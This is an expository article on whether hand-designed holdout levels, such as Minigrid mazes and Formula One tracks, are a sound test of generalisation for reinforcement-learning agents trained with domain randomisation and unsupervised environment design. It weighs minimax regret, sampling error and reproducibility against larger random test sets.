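# Why hand-designed holdout levels are a weak test of generalisation in procedurally generated reinforcement-learning environments

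## Levels, generators and what a test score estimates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers often train agents in procedurally generated environments, where a random generator builds a new level, such as a maze, race track or landscape, for each attempt, so the agent has to learn a skill that carries over between levels. To test whether it has, they commonly score the trained agent on a small set of levels that people designed by hand and kept out of training. Researchers disagree about how well scores on these hand-designed holdout levels measure generalisation, meaning performance on levels the agent has never seen.

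Testing agents on unseen levels departs from older practice. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research in the field tests agents on the same environment they trained on, and that these agents often fail when the environment changes slightly.

An agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches its goal, fails or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1, so that a reward r at step t counts as γᵗr. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

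### A maze, its level space and its generator

Much of the evidence comes from a simple maze based on Minigrid, a library of small grid worlds. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid of 15 × 15 cells with a solid border, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 cells for walls, a goal and the agent's starting position. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 250 steps to reach the goal. Its reward is 1 − T/250 if it arrives at step T and zero if it never arrives. Because it observes only a small square of cells in front of it, it has to explore and remember where it has been. The square is 7 × 7 cells in this version and 5 × 5 in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024).

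A level, θ, is one fixed arrangement of walls, goal and start. The level space, Θ, is the set of all arrangements that the environment's parameters allow. For the maze, there are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to put exactly 60 walls into 169 cells, even before counting the possible positions of the goal and the agent. The same terms apply to very different environments, including the traffic scenarios of *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026).

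A generator is a program that draws levels at random, and so defines a probability distribution over Θ. The same level space can have many generators. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator that places between 0 and 60 walls at random, while *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares a fixed budget of 25 wall placements with a budget drawn uniformly from 0 to 60. Nearly empty rooms appear regularly when the budget varies, but almost never when it is fixed at 25.

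None of these distributions is the true one. Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) stress in *JaxUED* that the standard formal model of such environments specifies the set of levels but not their probabilities. Their software library therefore requires the user to supply the levels. Performance on the "average maze" is undefined until someone chooses a generator.

Random placement also produces mazes in which walls cut the goal off from the start, so no policy can complete them. A level is solvable if some policy can complete it. Most of the quantities below make sense only when unsolvable levels are excluded.

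### What "generalisation" can mean

The success rate p(θ) is the probability that a given policy solves level θ. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic maze, because the policy samples its actions at random. Testers estimate it as the fraction of several episodes that succeed. This estimate is noisy; with ten episodes and a true rate of 0.5, its standard error is about 0.16. The success rate also does not measure speed, whereas the return is higher when the policy solves the level faster.

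Write G for the training generator, Q for some other distribution over levels, and Θ* for the solvable levels. At least five quantities then have a claim to the name "generalisation":

- the mean over the training generator, E[p(θ)] with θ drawn from G;
- the mean over another distribution, E[p(θ)] with θ drawn from Q;
- the mean over a fixed list of n chosen levels, (p(θ₁) + … + p(θₙ))/n;
- the minimum of p(θ) over all θ in Θ*;
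- the mean over the worst share, say the 10 per cent of solvable levels on which this agent does worst, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Kirk and colleagues' framework covers the three means. The researcher picks a set of test levels, and the objective is the expected return on that set. The test is in-distribution if the levels come from G and out-of-distribution otherwise. Researchers often also report the generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score, but an agent that acts at random will usually have a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any single general measure of progress exists, because the different aims people call generalisation can conflict.

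They can conflict in a world of four levels. In this invented example all four are solvable:

| Level | Share under G | Share under Q | Agent A's p(θ) | Agent B's p(θ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ₁, open room | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| θ₂, scattered walls | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| θ₃, dense clutter | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| θ₄, long winding corridor | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

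The scores that follow are:

| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over G | 0.91 | 0.87 | A |
| Mean over Q | 0.50 | 0.67 | B |
| Mean over the list θ₂, θ₄ | 0.88 | 0.70 | A |
| Worst 10 per cent under G | 0.24 | 0.58 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

Agent A fails nine times in ten on θ₃, but θ₃ makes up only 8 per cent of what the generator produces, so the failure lowers A's mean by about seven points. The fixed list leaves out θ₃, so its score does not reflect the failure. If the tester had listed θ₃ and θ₄ instead, B would have won by 0.55 to 0.45. The two agents also have different worst levels, θ₃ for A and θ₄ for B, so a tester cannot infer one agent's worst level from the other's. The worst 10 per cent still depends on G, which determines how much of that tenth each level fills, so only the minimum is independent of any weighting.

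These quantities also differ in how well a tester can estimate them. A score on a fixed list of levels estimates the mean success rate over that list, and running more episodes makes the estimate more precise for those levels only. Applying the estimate to other levels requires an argument that they resemble the ones tested. Random sampling justifies this for levels from the same generator. Because success rates lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of a mean over n independently drawn levels is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.005 for 10,000 levels. Such a sample can't establish the minimum success rate, because the worst level may be too rare to appear in it.

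### Regret and the worst case

The minimum matters because of what an influential family of training methods aims to achieve. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers supply only an environment with free parameters and let the training method choose the levels. They called this unsupervised environment design (UED) and treated it as a game between the agent and a teacher that picks levels.

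Dennis and colleagues took candidate objectives for the teacher from decision theory. Sampling every level with equal probability corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Picking the level on which the agent scores lowest corresponds to Wald's maximin principle, but in a maze this leads the teacher to wall in the goal, so every policy scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues chose Savage's rule of minimax regret instead.

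Regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the return the agent obtains there. With U_θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ for the best policy on that level,

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π).

A walled-in goal now gains the teacher nothing, because the best possible return is also zero. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over the whole level space is as small as possible:

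π_MMR ∈ argmin_π max_{θ∈Θ} Regret_θ(π).

If an episode scores 1 when the agent solves the level and 0 when it does not, and the best policy for each solvable level always solves it, then regret is 1 − p(θ) on solvable levels, where p(θ) is the agent's success rate, and 0 on the rest. Making the largest regret small is therefore the same as making the minimum success rate on solvable levels large. Rutherford and colleagues use 1 − p(θ), restricted to solvable levels, as their stand-in for exact regret. In the four-level example, agent A's largest regret is 0.90 and agent B's is 0.50, so B ranks higher under the rule.

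Dennis and colleagues also proved the stronger result that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible, if three conditions hold. Every outcome must be either a success or a failure, the returns within each class must differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and at least one policy must succeed on every level where success is possible. The maze's own reward breaks the second condition, because a very slow success earns close to 0 and a quick one close to 1. Scoring levels only as solved or unsolved satisfies it. The third condition may not hold either, because the agent has a five-by-five view and a limit of 250 steps.

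Either way, the promise concerns the worst solvable level, so a test of it has to include levels where the agent does badly. The average score over any set of levels can be high even when the minimum is near zero, as agent A's scores show.

### The training methods and the other environments

Five training methods recur in the evidence.

- Domain randomisation (DR) trains on levels drawn at random from the generator, with no selection. Within UED it amounts to a teacher that values every level equally.
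- PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a teacher to build levels and a second agent, the antagonist, to play them alongside the main one. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the main agent's, an approximation of regret.
- Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) draws random levels, scores each by an estimate of how much the agent still has to learn there, and replays the high scorers. Jiang and colleagues added a robust version, PLR⊥, which updates the policy only on replayed levels.
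- ACCEL, from Parker-Holder and colleagues, extends PLR by making small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeping the results that score well.
- Sampling For Learnability (SFL), from Rutherford and colleagues, runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p), which are the levels it solves about half the time.

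All of these except DR change the mix of levels as the agent improves. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a separate distribution over levels for each training iteration. An agent trained with PLR or SFL therefore learns from a different distribution than G, even though G generated every level.

Besides the maze, three environments come up repeatedly. JaxNav puts one or more wheeled robots, which sense distances by laser, on a continuous 11-by-11-metre map with walls covering up to 60 per cent of it. XLand-Minigrid gives the agent a 13-by-13 grid of four rooms and a task from a bank of three million, each with its own goal and rules for how objects interact. Craftax is an open-ended survival and crafting game in a randomly generated grid world. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues,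 2025) uses it as one of its environments.

### When the promise holds

The minimax regret guarantee applies only once training has reached an equilibrium. For PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues proved that the main agent follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and if the teacher and the antagonist jointly play their best response to the main agent. Jiang and colleagues proved an equilibrium result for PLR⊥ but said they had no guarantee that training would reach the equilibrium. The same result applies to ACCEL, under the same condition.

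Monette and colleagues think PAIRED's training is unlikely to converge. Its agent and teacher are both neural networks, which makes the objective nonconvex on one side and nonconcave on the other, and there is little theoretical assurance that training on such an objective converges. They replace the teacher network with a probability distribution over a finite set of levels, and prove that this version converges to an approximate local equilibrium, where small adjustments no longer help either side much. In their experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because the agents performed better without them.

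Reaching equilibrium may not be enough either. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends, with a return of 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its regret stays at 1. If there are also ordinary mazes worth 0.9 each, an agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on them, which is within the minimax regret bound of 1. A regret-maximising teacher will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues found in experiments that learning stalls in this way.

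Regret is also hard to measure during training because it requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has in a complex environment. PLR and ACCEL therefore rely on substitutes computed from the agent's own predictions of its return. Rutherford and colleagues checked two common substitutes on 2,500 JaxNav levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. One had no correlation with learnability, p(1 − p), and a slight correlation with the success rate, p. The other tracked learnability weakly and with so much noise that mastered levels also got high priority. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also report that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem worsens as the environment grows, and they propose a new approximation. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues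 (2025) add a term to the regret estimate for how badly a learned model predicts the environment's next state. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of regret.

So none of these methods guarantees a robust agent. Testers have to check whether an agent copes with its worst solvable levels, and the answer they get depends on which levels they use.

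## The case for hand-designed test levels

Dennis and colleagues gave the original reason for testing on hand-designed levels when they introduced PAIRED. They argued that an agent has to cope with conditions its developers did not foresee if it is to be useful in the real world. They therefore tested their agents on mazes quite unlike the training levels, without first training them on those mazes, which researchers call zero-shot transfer.

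### How the maze suite grew

The first suite had six tests, and only three were hard mazes drawn by a person. Two were random mazes with a number of walls outside the training range, which Dennis and colleagues expected every method to handle. Four Rooms had an ordinary number of walls, arranged in a way that random placement would rarely produce, but the agent could usually reach the goal in almost a straight line. The three hard mazes, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, required much longer routes. Dennis and colleagues used a separate validation set for tuning, with a different maze, a different labyrinth, a nine-room level and random mazes with 5 and 40 walls.

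In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues kept the three hard mazes and added five more. The table lists all eight, with average scores for DR and PLR⊥ after 250 million steps of training on mazes with at most 25 walls.

| Test maze | First used | Layout | What the agent has to do | DR | PLR⊥ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SixteenRooms | 2020 | fixed | find a way through up to 16 rooms | 0.9 | 0.8 |
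| SixteenRooms2 | 2021 | fixed | the same, in a second layout | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth | 2020 | fixed | follow a spiral | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth2 | 2021 | fixed | follow a rotated copy of the spiral | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 2020 | fixed | search a branching maze and back out of dead ends | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Maze2 | 2021 | fixed | search a second branching maze | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PerfectMaze | 2021 | new each attempt | solve a freshly generated maze | 0.3 | 0.6 |
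| LargeCorridor | 2021 | new each attempt | find the corridor that ends at the goal, backing out of the others | 0.7 | 0.8 |

PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor are structured test families, in which a person chose the kind of maze and a program draws a new instance for each attempt, so "hand-designed" describes the suite only loosely. The documentation of *AMaze*, a later reimplementation of these mazes, calls its test set human-designed but lists five members that a program generates: SmallCorridor, LargeCorridor, FourRooms, Crossing and PerfectMaze.

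Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) introduced *minimax*, a software library for fast UED experiments that includes AMaze. They reproduced the whole earlier benchmark so that users could compare results directly. Coward and colleagues then took JaxUED's holdout levels from the 2021 paper and the ACCEL paper.

Researchers still test agents on hand-designed levels. In January 2026 Mead and colleagues reported results on eight mazes: two versions of SixteenRooms, three labyrinths and three called StandardMaze. *PACE* (2026), which proposes another UED method, uses 12 human-designed levels. It separately tests agents on a very large PerfectMaze, where they succeeded in 72.3 per cent of attempts.

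*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) has the most ambitious recent set. Its agents receive a level and an instruction, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", encoded as a small finite-state machine. The set contains 150 pairs of level and instruction, hand-designed to test long-term planning, exploration and the ability to work out unstated steps. The designers spread objects thinly across rooms, surrounded the important ones with distractors, or put them behind locked doors.

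Three of the problems show what Furelos-Blanco and colleagues wanted to test. In Myopic, the agent has to face a square, but unlocking the blue door to reach the nearest one makes the problem unsolvable. In Patrol, the instruction doesn't mention the keys the agent needs to open the doors. Choice combines the two difficulties, so the agent has to explore while leaving some doors locked. They knew the main criticism of hand-designed tests and reported the results next to CVaR on a large random sample.

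### Resemblance to tasks people care about

Rutherford and colleagues call hand-designed levels arbitrary but accept that they show how agents perform on "human-relevant tasks". The rooms, corridors and dead ends in these levels are also found in real buildings, while most layouts in the level space look like scattered obstacles.

Car racing is a clearer case than the mazes. In the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on random closed tracks, each a smooth curve through 12 control points, and tested them on copies of 20 official Formula One circuits. These circuits clearly matter to racing, because people race on them. PLR⊥ averaged a return of 534 across the circuits, compared with 341 for DR and 19 for PAIRED. Someone who wanted a driver for real circuits would learn more from those numbers than from an average over random curves.

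Patrol is realistic in a different way. People who give instructions leave out steps that seem obvious to them, and a generator that samples instructions and levels independently doesn't account for what a person would find obvious.

This defence works only if the designers know which tasks matter and can show that the test levels resemble them. They can do this for Formula One, but it is much less clear what a spiral labyrinth in a grid of 169 cells represents. The defence also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of UED, because Dennis and colleagues wrote that the method may be unnecessary where a designer can easily list all the important cases. The people who most need UED are therefore those who cannot write a complete test list. They may still be able to name a few cases that any acceptable agent should handle, and a hand-designed suite can check those.

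### Structure that a random generator rarely produces

Dennis and colleagues were mainly interested in transfer. Random wall placement is unlikely to produce long continuous walls, so an agent trained on it seldom has to follow a corridor or return from a dead end. A test set from the same generator would also seldom require this, so an agent could score well on it with neither skill.

Mazes of this kind are rare, and solving them takes a skill that navigating around scattered obstacles does not require. The rarity of the exact layout is irrelevant, since every particular arrangement of 60 walls is extremely rare.

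The first results fitted this account. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, agents trained against a teacher that minimised their reward in 10 per cent, and DR's agents in none. In Maze the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, but DR's complete failure is hard to attribute to noise. Dennis and colleagues suggested that PAIRED did better because its teacher had built levels that locally resembled parts of a maze, although nothing in its training specified what a maze was.

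Researchers can also make this kind of test harder by changing only the training levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* trains some agents on sparse grids with 25 walls and others on grids with 0 to 60 walls, then tests both groups on the same mazes. The gap between training and test levels is wider for the agents trained with 25 walls.

Training on random mazes can also be enough to solve most of the suite, which limits what the suite can establish. When Jiang and colleagues raised the training budget from 25 walls to 50, DR and all the replay-based methods solved nearly all the test mazes after about 500 million steps. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, where the methods scored about the same. Random mazes with 50 walls apparently contain enough structure to teach most of the skills the suite tests. Jiang and colleagues judged the 50-wall setting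 too easy for comparing methods and reported the 25-wall results as their main ones.

A hand-drawn maze tests transfer only relative to a particular training generator. For the argument to hold, the maze's structure has to be rare in training, but the skill it tests has to be one that an agent could plausibly learn there anyway. The Formula One circuits meet the first condition because they never appear in training, since no curve through 12 control points can reproduce them. DR's moderate success suggests that they also meet the second. Random tracks occasionally contain hairpin bends, so DR's agents had already met some of the difficulties.

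### Known solvability and low cost

A person who designs a level can make sure that it has a solution. This is a small advantage in a plain maze, where a shortest-path algorithm such as the one in JaxUED can check whether the agent can reach the goal, but it matters far more in richer environments.

When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sampled instructions and levels independently, only 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable. An instruction might mention a red door in a level with no doors. Restricting instructions to objects in the level raised the share to 83.4 per cent but did not guarantee a solution, because a key might be present but out of reach. They point out that guaranteeing one may require solving the problem while generating it. An agent's failures on unsolvable problems tell a tester nothing about its ability. A designer can work through each of 150 problems once to confirm that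 it is solvable, then reuse the set indefinitely.

Hand-designed suites also take little compute to run. Eight mazes with 100 attempts each make 800 episodes, or at most 200,000 steps under the 250-step limit. The sampled test that Rutherford and colleagues propose starts with ten episodes on each of 10,000 levels, which is up to 25 million steps for every trained agent. The original Minigrid simulator runs at most about 16,000 steps a second, according to the speed comparison in *minimax*. At that rate, counting only the simulator, the eight mazes take about 13 seconds and the sampled levels take 26 minutes. A study that trains five methods ten times each would need almost a day to run all its agents on the sampled levels.

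This advantage has largely disappeared for mazes. *minimax* reaches two million steps a second with 1,024 mazes in parallel, so the 25 million steps take about 13 seconds. Saving evaluation time remains a good reason for a small suite only where the simulator is slow, as it may be for a detailed physical model, or where each episode involves a real machine. The designers' time also counts, and it grows with every level they add.

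### The same levels in every paper

A fixed list of test levels lets one group check another's work. On the shared maze suite, the 2021 code base had produced mean solve rates of 0.62 for DR, 0.71 for PLR⊥ and 0.75 for ACCEL, which looked like a clear benefit from choosing training levels carefully. Coward and colleagues wrote new implementations, tested them on the same suite and obtained 0.69 for DR, 0.66 for PLR⊥ and 0.72 for ACCEL. The advantage had almost vanished, and they reported being surprised by how well plain random training performed. If they had also drawn new test levels, readers could have attributed the difference to the levels.

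A random test set can be as reproducible as a hand-designed one if researchers publish the generator and its random seed, or the list of sampled levels. The benefit comes from everyone using the same levels, however those levels were made. Hand-designed suites were practical because they were available first and were small enough to print in a paper.

Sharing test levels does not make results comparable unless the rest of the experiment also matches. When Coward and colleagues limited training mazes to 25 walls, DR's score on the same test levels fell from 0.69 to 0.54. Papers can also report different scores for the same implementation. Coward and colleagues list 0.70 for PLR⊥ in the minimax library, but the *minimax* paper reports 0.82, possibly because the two draw on different versions of the results.

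The lists have also changed. DR averaged 0.4 on the eight mazes used in 2021 and 0.76 on the eight that Mead and colleagues used, but the two lists have only four names in common, so nobody can tell from the averages how much the training improved. *PACE* uses 12 levels, and readers can't compare its average with the other two.

Finally, a shared test is fair only if researchers don't tune their methods on it. Dennis and colleagues used their separate validation levels to avoid this. Jiang and colleagues, however, chose settings by performance on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, three of the eight tests in their results.

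### Failures a person can read

When an agent fails on a level with an obvious structure, a researcher can often see what went wrong by watching the attempt. Jiang and colleagues defend mazes in *minimax* partly because the agent's behaviour is easy to follow and difficulty rises in ways people understand, such as with the distance to the goal and the number of obstacles. Watching can also show how an agent succeeds, which can't be learned from a solve rate alone. In the 2021 experiments, for example, PLR⊥'s agent had learned something close to the right-hand rule, in which you get through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

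Results for separate levels can narrow down a weakness even without watching. In the experiments of Mead and colleagues, DR averaged 0.76 over the eight mazes and SFL averaged 0.88. The breakdown shows where the difference lies:

| Test maze | DR | SFL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SixteenRooms | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StandardMaze | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| StandardMaze2 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
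| StandardMaze3 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Labyrinth | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| LabyrinthFlipped | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

DR's agents have no trouble with rooms and little with the standard mazes, but they fail in labyrinths more than half the time. The standard errors on the labyrinths are large, between 0.12 and 0.16, so the small difference on the first one may be due to chance. The general pattern is still clear and gives researchers a starting point.

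Failure on a level is good evidence that an agent lacks a skill only if the level tests mainly that skill. Jiang and colleagues said that both Maze and LargeCorridor require backtracking, but in their results DR scored 0.0 on Maze and 0.7 on LargeCorridor. An inability to backtrack therefore can't fully explain the failure on Maze. The agent might cope with one wrong turn but not with several in a row, or it might run out of time on the longer route. To separate these explanations, a tester would need a series of mazes that differ in one respect at a time, which a handful of hand-designed levels does not provide.

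Furelos-Blanco and colleagues design each problem around a particular mistake. In Myopic, the mistake is opening the blue door, and anyone watching can see an agent make it. Researchers can also watch agents fail on random levels, but it is harder to say what those levels were testing.

### Generators that an agent can learn

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmark of grid puzzles, argues for hand-made tasks on more general grounds. If a program generates all the tasks, a solver can master them by recovering that program. It then already has what it needs to solve further tasks from the program, even though they look new to the tester. High scores show that the solver has learned one program's regularities, but may not show much ability to handle other tasks.

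A maze agent can exploit regularities in its level generator without reconstructing the generator's code. Suppose the generator scatters a few walls at random. Most goals are then reachable by a fairly direct path, so an agent that heads across open space and sidesteps obstacles will succeed on most levels. It will keep succeeding on new levels from the same generator, because they share this regularity. A hand-drawn labyrinth exposes the shortcut because it has no such direct path to the goal.

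How far this favours drawing levels by hand depends on whether designers' habits are harder to learn than a program. Designers do repeat themselves. Of the 150 problems in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, all but six keep the training levels' division into equal rooms, and most of the instructions are simple sequences like those in training. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues made the problems new by changing where the objects are and what the instructions leave out. The labyrinths and sixteen-room levels have been public for years, so a developer could fit a method to them without recovering any generator. Chollet's argument is strongest for tasks that are varied, new and unknown to the developers, and the maze suite is no longer new or unknown.

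The argument counts against testing on the program that produced the training levels. A compromise is to generate test levels with a second program, whose different regularities would expose the same shortcut. PerfectMaze already does this. It can keep generating new mazes, and DR's score of 0.3 indicates that training on randomly placed walls does not prepare an agent for them especially well.

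## The case against hand-designed test levels

Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary, so a score on them is "not representative of general performance". They also object that these levels don't test a central claim of UED, that its agents cope with the worst solvable levels. Their paper states both objections in a sentence and does not explain the reasoning. Both are largely right, but each needs a correction.

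### What a list of levels represents

A short list of hand-designed levels and a large sample both cover almost none of the level space, so coverage is no reason to prefer the sample. There are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to place 60 walls in the maze. The usual suite contains about ten levels, and even a sample of 10,000 covers less than one part in 10⁴² of the space.

The real difference lies in how the levels were picked. Suppose a tester wants to know E[p(θ)], an agent's mean success rate over a generator G, and measures its average score on n levels. The error splits into two parts:

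score − E[p(θ)] = (score − mean of p over the n levels) + (mean of p over the n levels − E[p(θ)]).

More episodes shrink the first bracket but not the second, which depends only on which levels are in the test.

If the n levels are independent random draws from G, the second bracket is zero on average. Its typical size is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the success rate between levels. The size of the level space does not appear in this formula, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. If a person chose the levels, the formula does not apply, and the scores on the list give no information about the second bracket's size or sign.

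This supports the first objection, except for the phrase "general performance". A random sample of levels does not represent general performance either, because no generator is the true one. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) show how much depends on the choice of generator. They trained five simulated four-legged robots on random terrain, and used one of them, W01-TEK, to set the terrain parameter ranges so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. The best training method solved about 43 per cent of full-difficulty levels on that robot, but no method solved more than 5 per cent on any of three others.

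Random sampling moves the arbitrary choice from the levels to the generator. This is still an improvement, because a researcher can describe a generator in a few lines and readers can see what kinds of level it favours. The score is also a valid estimate of a defined quantity, whereas nobody can name the distribution that a list of eight mazes came from.

The make-up of a list can also decide a comparison. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* tests several modified versions of PAIRED on 12 mazes, after training with 25 walls. One modification is an entropy bonus, which rewards the teacher and both agents for varying their actions. Another is behavioural cloning, in which the main agent learns to imitate the antagonist (one-way) or each learns to imitate the other (two-way). Seven of the 12 test mazes are labyrinths, sixteen-room levels or levels named Maze.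 The remaining five are two corridor levels, FourRooms, a level with walls to cross, and PerfectMaze. Averaging the published solve rates over each group gives:

| Method | All 12 | Labyrinths, mazes and sixteen rooms (7) | Others (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLR⊥ | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus, one-way cloning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
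| PAIRED, entropy bonus, two-way cloning | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The paper concludes that only one-way cloning helps in this setting, which is true of the seven mazes in the first group. On the other five, the three versions with an entropy bonus score about the same, and cloning in either direction makes little difference. With only five training runs per method, the small differences are not meaningful, but the gap between 0.59 and 0.23 is hard to attribute to chance. If the suite had more corridors and fewer labyrinths, the paper might have reached a different conclusion about cloning.

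### How precise a short test can be

Suppose the success rate varies between levels with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error from the choice of levels is then 0.3/√10 ≈ 0.095 for ten levels and 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003 for 10,000. Comparing two agents on the same levels removes the error from difficulty that affects both equally, but not the error from levels that are hard for only one of them.

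The figure of 0.095 also assumes that the ten levels were drawn at random. There is no valid figure for ten chosen levels. The error bars in published results do not provide one, because they usually describe the variation between training runs. Coward and colleagues, for example, report the standard deviation over ten runs, all tested on the same suite, so their error bars do not measure how much the average would vary between suites.

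A standard deviation of 0.3 between levels may be too low for mazes. In one set of results in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, agents trained with one-way cloning alone solved the level Maze3 at a rate of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.20 over five training runs. This is exactly the result if four runs always solve the maze and one never does. Several other entries in the same results have a similar pattern. If each agent solves most mazes either nearly always or nearly never, the standard deviation between levels can approach 0.5, and the standard error for ten random levels can approach 0.16.

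Testing on more levels does not remove the other main source of error, which is luck in training. Gilewicz and colleagues tested every agent on 2,048 random levels at each of several difficulties, with eight episodes per level. On W01-TEK, one version of PAIRED averaged 70.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points between its five training runs. With that much variation, a statistical test could not distinguish it from the best method, which scored 91.2 per cent, and only more training runs would establish how it ranks. The same test did distinguish a method that scored 90.2 per cent from the best one, because its runs had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

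### Failures that a short list misses

The second objection concerns the worst case. Imagine an agent that always fails on 5 per cent of solvable levels and always succeeds on the rest. The probability that ten random levels include none of its failures is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. More often than not, then, the agent would get a perfect score. The same calculation for other failure rates and test sizes gives the probability of missing every failure:

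| Share of levels the agent fails on | 10 random levels | 150 random levels | 10,000 random levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 0.60 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.90 | 0.22 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

A tester can also work backwards from a perfect score to the failure rates it rules out. After ten successes on ten random levels, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the agent fails on less than 26 per cent of levels. After 10,000 successes on 10,000 random levels, the limit is 0.03 per cent. Neither result proves that the agent can solve every level, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

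When a short suite does include a failure, the average can still hide it, unless the researchers publish a score for each level.

Rutherford and colleagues go slightly too far, however, in claiming that a hand-designed suite doesn't test worst-case robustness. An agent's lowest success rate across all solvable levels can't be higher than its lowest on the solvable levels in the suite. Failing a single solvable test maze therefore shows that an agent isn't robust, no matter who designed the maze or why. DR's success rate of 0.0 on the original Maze level showed this for DR. A suite can refute a claim of robustness but do very little to confirm one, because success on ten levels doesn't show that the agent would succeed on the rest.

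### Whether designers do better than chance

The probability of 0.60 applies to levels drawn at random, but designers try to choose levels that agents will find hard. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, for example, describe three of their 150 hand-designed problems as challenging and report the results on those separately.

Good judgement of this kind can greatly reduce the number of levels needed to find a failure. Suppose each level a designer picks has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a failure, compared with 5 per cent for a random level, and that the chances are independent. The probability that ten of the designer's levels expose no failure is then 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. It would take about 70 random levels to get the probability that low.

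Some evidence suggests that the maze suite is harder than a random sample. Coward and colleagues' agents succeeded in roughly 70 per cent of their attempts on it. Rutherford and colleagues, whose baseline methods came from the same software library, found that every method solved the vast majority of 10,000 random mazes. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their agents differently.

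Hand-designed levels are often not independent tests, because designers tend to draw variations on a theme. The test suite in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* has two labyrinths, one a rotated copy of the other. After training with 25 walls, the two versions of PAIRED that used cloning without an entropy bonus scored 0.0 on both labyrinths, and the original PAIRED scored 0.27 and 0.32. An agent's result on one labyrinth largely predicts its result on the other, so the second is unlikely to reveal anything new. A suite of 12 levels may contain only five or six separate tests.

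Designers also pick levels that look hard to people, but agents may find other things hard. A person would probably expect four rooms to be easier than sixteen, but in the same experiments PLR⊥'s agents solved SixteenRooms in 87 per cent of attempts and FourRooms in 51 per cent. The levels may also differ in size or time limit, which a designer who judges by the number of rooms would miss too. PAIRED with an entropy bonus scored 0.11 on Maze, 0.11 on Maze2 and 0.69 on Maze3, though the names suggest three variants of one design.

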